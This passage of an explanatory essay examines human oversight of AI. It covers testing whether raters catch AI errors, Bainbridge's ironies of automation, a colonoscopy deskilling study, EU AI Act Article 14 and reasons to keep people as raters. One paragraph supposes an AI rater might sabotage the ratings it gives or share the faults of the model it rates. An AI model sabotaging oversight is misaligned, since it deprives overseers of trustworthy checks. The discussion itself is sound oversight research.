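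This measurement needs known AI errors, which become scarcer as the AI improves. Around 100 errors, judged by both assisted and unaided raters, would probably be enough to detect a fall as large as the one Shi and colleagues found, from about 37 per cent of errors corrected to 21 per cent. An AI that is wrong on 35 per cent of items makes 100 errors in fewer than 300 items, but one that is wrong on 2 per cent takes 5,000 items to make that many, and somebody has to know the right answer to each item. Planting errors, as OpenAI did when it tested CriticGPT, takes less work, but planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. The test should include errors the AI made confidently, because people will never see those if a router sends them only the uncertain items.

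Test results also go out of date as raters gain practice, and a new model will make different mistakes, so an organisation needs to repeat its tests when either happens. Jain and colleagues expect testing to get harder as AI systems approach experts' level, because experts will find it more difficult to supply correct answers for comparison.

### People kept as a backstop

Many plans for overseeing AI let it do most of the work and rely on a person to step in when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this arrangement is weaker than it looks. She was writing mainly about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, whose designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

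An operator who only watches loses the skills she needs to take over. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while unpractised ones make it swing above and below the target. Operators need more skill in an emergency than in normal running because something unusual is happening. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly can't do that.

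Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to look for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, a person asked to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept has been given "an impossible task". A rater who has to approve AI work that is beyond her ability is in much the same position.

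Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time ran well partly because their operators had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. She concluded that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they would get the least practice. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She also described a study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Asking raters to answer before they see the AI's answer could make their performance worse for the same reason.

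Her paper is a short argument with few measurements. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the effect among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date.

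The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

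The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so another change that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The estimated fall in the odds of finding an adenoma was 27 per cent before adjusting for age and sex and 31 per cent after. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination.

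Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose their skills. They may instead have changed how they searched the image. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they used AI, and suggested that doctors wait for the software's marks. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may practise spotting growths less and attend more to other parts of the examination. They thought this was unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They proposed measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work without it.

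Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real. The medical evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study reassuring.

If the effect is real, it would also distort the comparisons used to measure the value of AI help. A review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors in the unaided groups might have lost some of their skill at working without AI, which would account for part of that difference. The same could happen in a study of raters who use an AI assistant every day, because their unaided scores could be lower than they would have been without that daily use.

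### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should suit the level of risk and how independently the system acts.

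The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong. She must be able to interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces, which the article calls "automation bias". For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

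These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

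The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias will not help much by itself, since Jain and colleagues' raters relied too much on the AI despite warnings. Letting an overseer reverse an output can also make results worse if the overseer uses that power badly.

Jain and colleagues describe complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14. But the article's text does not require anyone to show that the overseer and the system do better together than the system alone. A person can also be useful without being the better judge of individual cases. She might stop a recruitment system that has started rejecting every applicant from one town, even if it usually picks candidates better than she would. Article 14 covers systems in use, so it does not generally govern how companies rate answers when they train a model.

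### Reasons to keep people that do not depend on accuracy

On accuracy alone, the case for AI overseers is getting stronger. Jain and colleagues' AI rater beat the crowd workers, and the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' debate study were right far more often than the people. AI overseers also cost less and work faster, and their attention does not decline after half an hour. Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone keeps outperforming people working with AI, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions. They still expect people to matter, partly because AI may keep some specific weaknesses and partly for reasons that accuracy scores do not capture.

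One of these reasons concerns values. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the more accurate judges of what people want, and that what people want changes. This argument is convincing when people judge what they themselves want, but weaker when a paid rater has to guess what somebody else would prefer, as in one of Shi and colleagues' tasks. An AI might guess better. The argument also doesn't require a person to rate every answer. People could write the rules that an AI rater applies, as in a method called constitutional AI, and then check a sample of its ratings.

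Another reason to keep people as raters is their independence. An AI rater might share the faults of the system it rates, or might sabotage the rating, and Jain and colleagues point out that society has much more experience of deciding when to trust people. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with those of unaided people, which is some evidence that AI raters share the faults of the systems they rate. People lose some of their independence when they see the AI's answer first, so keeping them for this reason means letting them work unaided at least some of the time, even if their ratings are then less accurate on average.

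The third reason is accountability. When a decision harms somebody, a person or an organisation should have to answer for it. Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems that had no human involvement. She also described the job of an operator who lacks the skill to take over as "very boring but very responsible". A rater who signs off hundreds of answers she cannot check can be blamed for a failure she had no real chance to prevent. It makes more sense to hold people accountable when they have the time, authority and information to refuse.

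These reasons justify keeping people in charge of what the AI should do and how it is tested, but they are weaker grounds for having a person approve every output. Companies may be able to replace most routine raters with AI once it outperforms them on tests with known answers, but they still need people to choose the tests, confirm the answers and look for failures that the tests miss. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails also applies to an AI overseer. Another AI could watch it, but people would then have to decide whether to trust that one. They would need regular practice at judging difficult cases without AI help, which they would lose if AI did all the routine rating.
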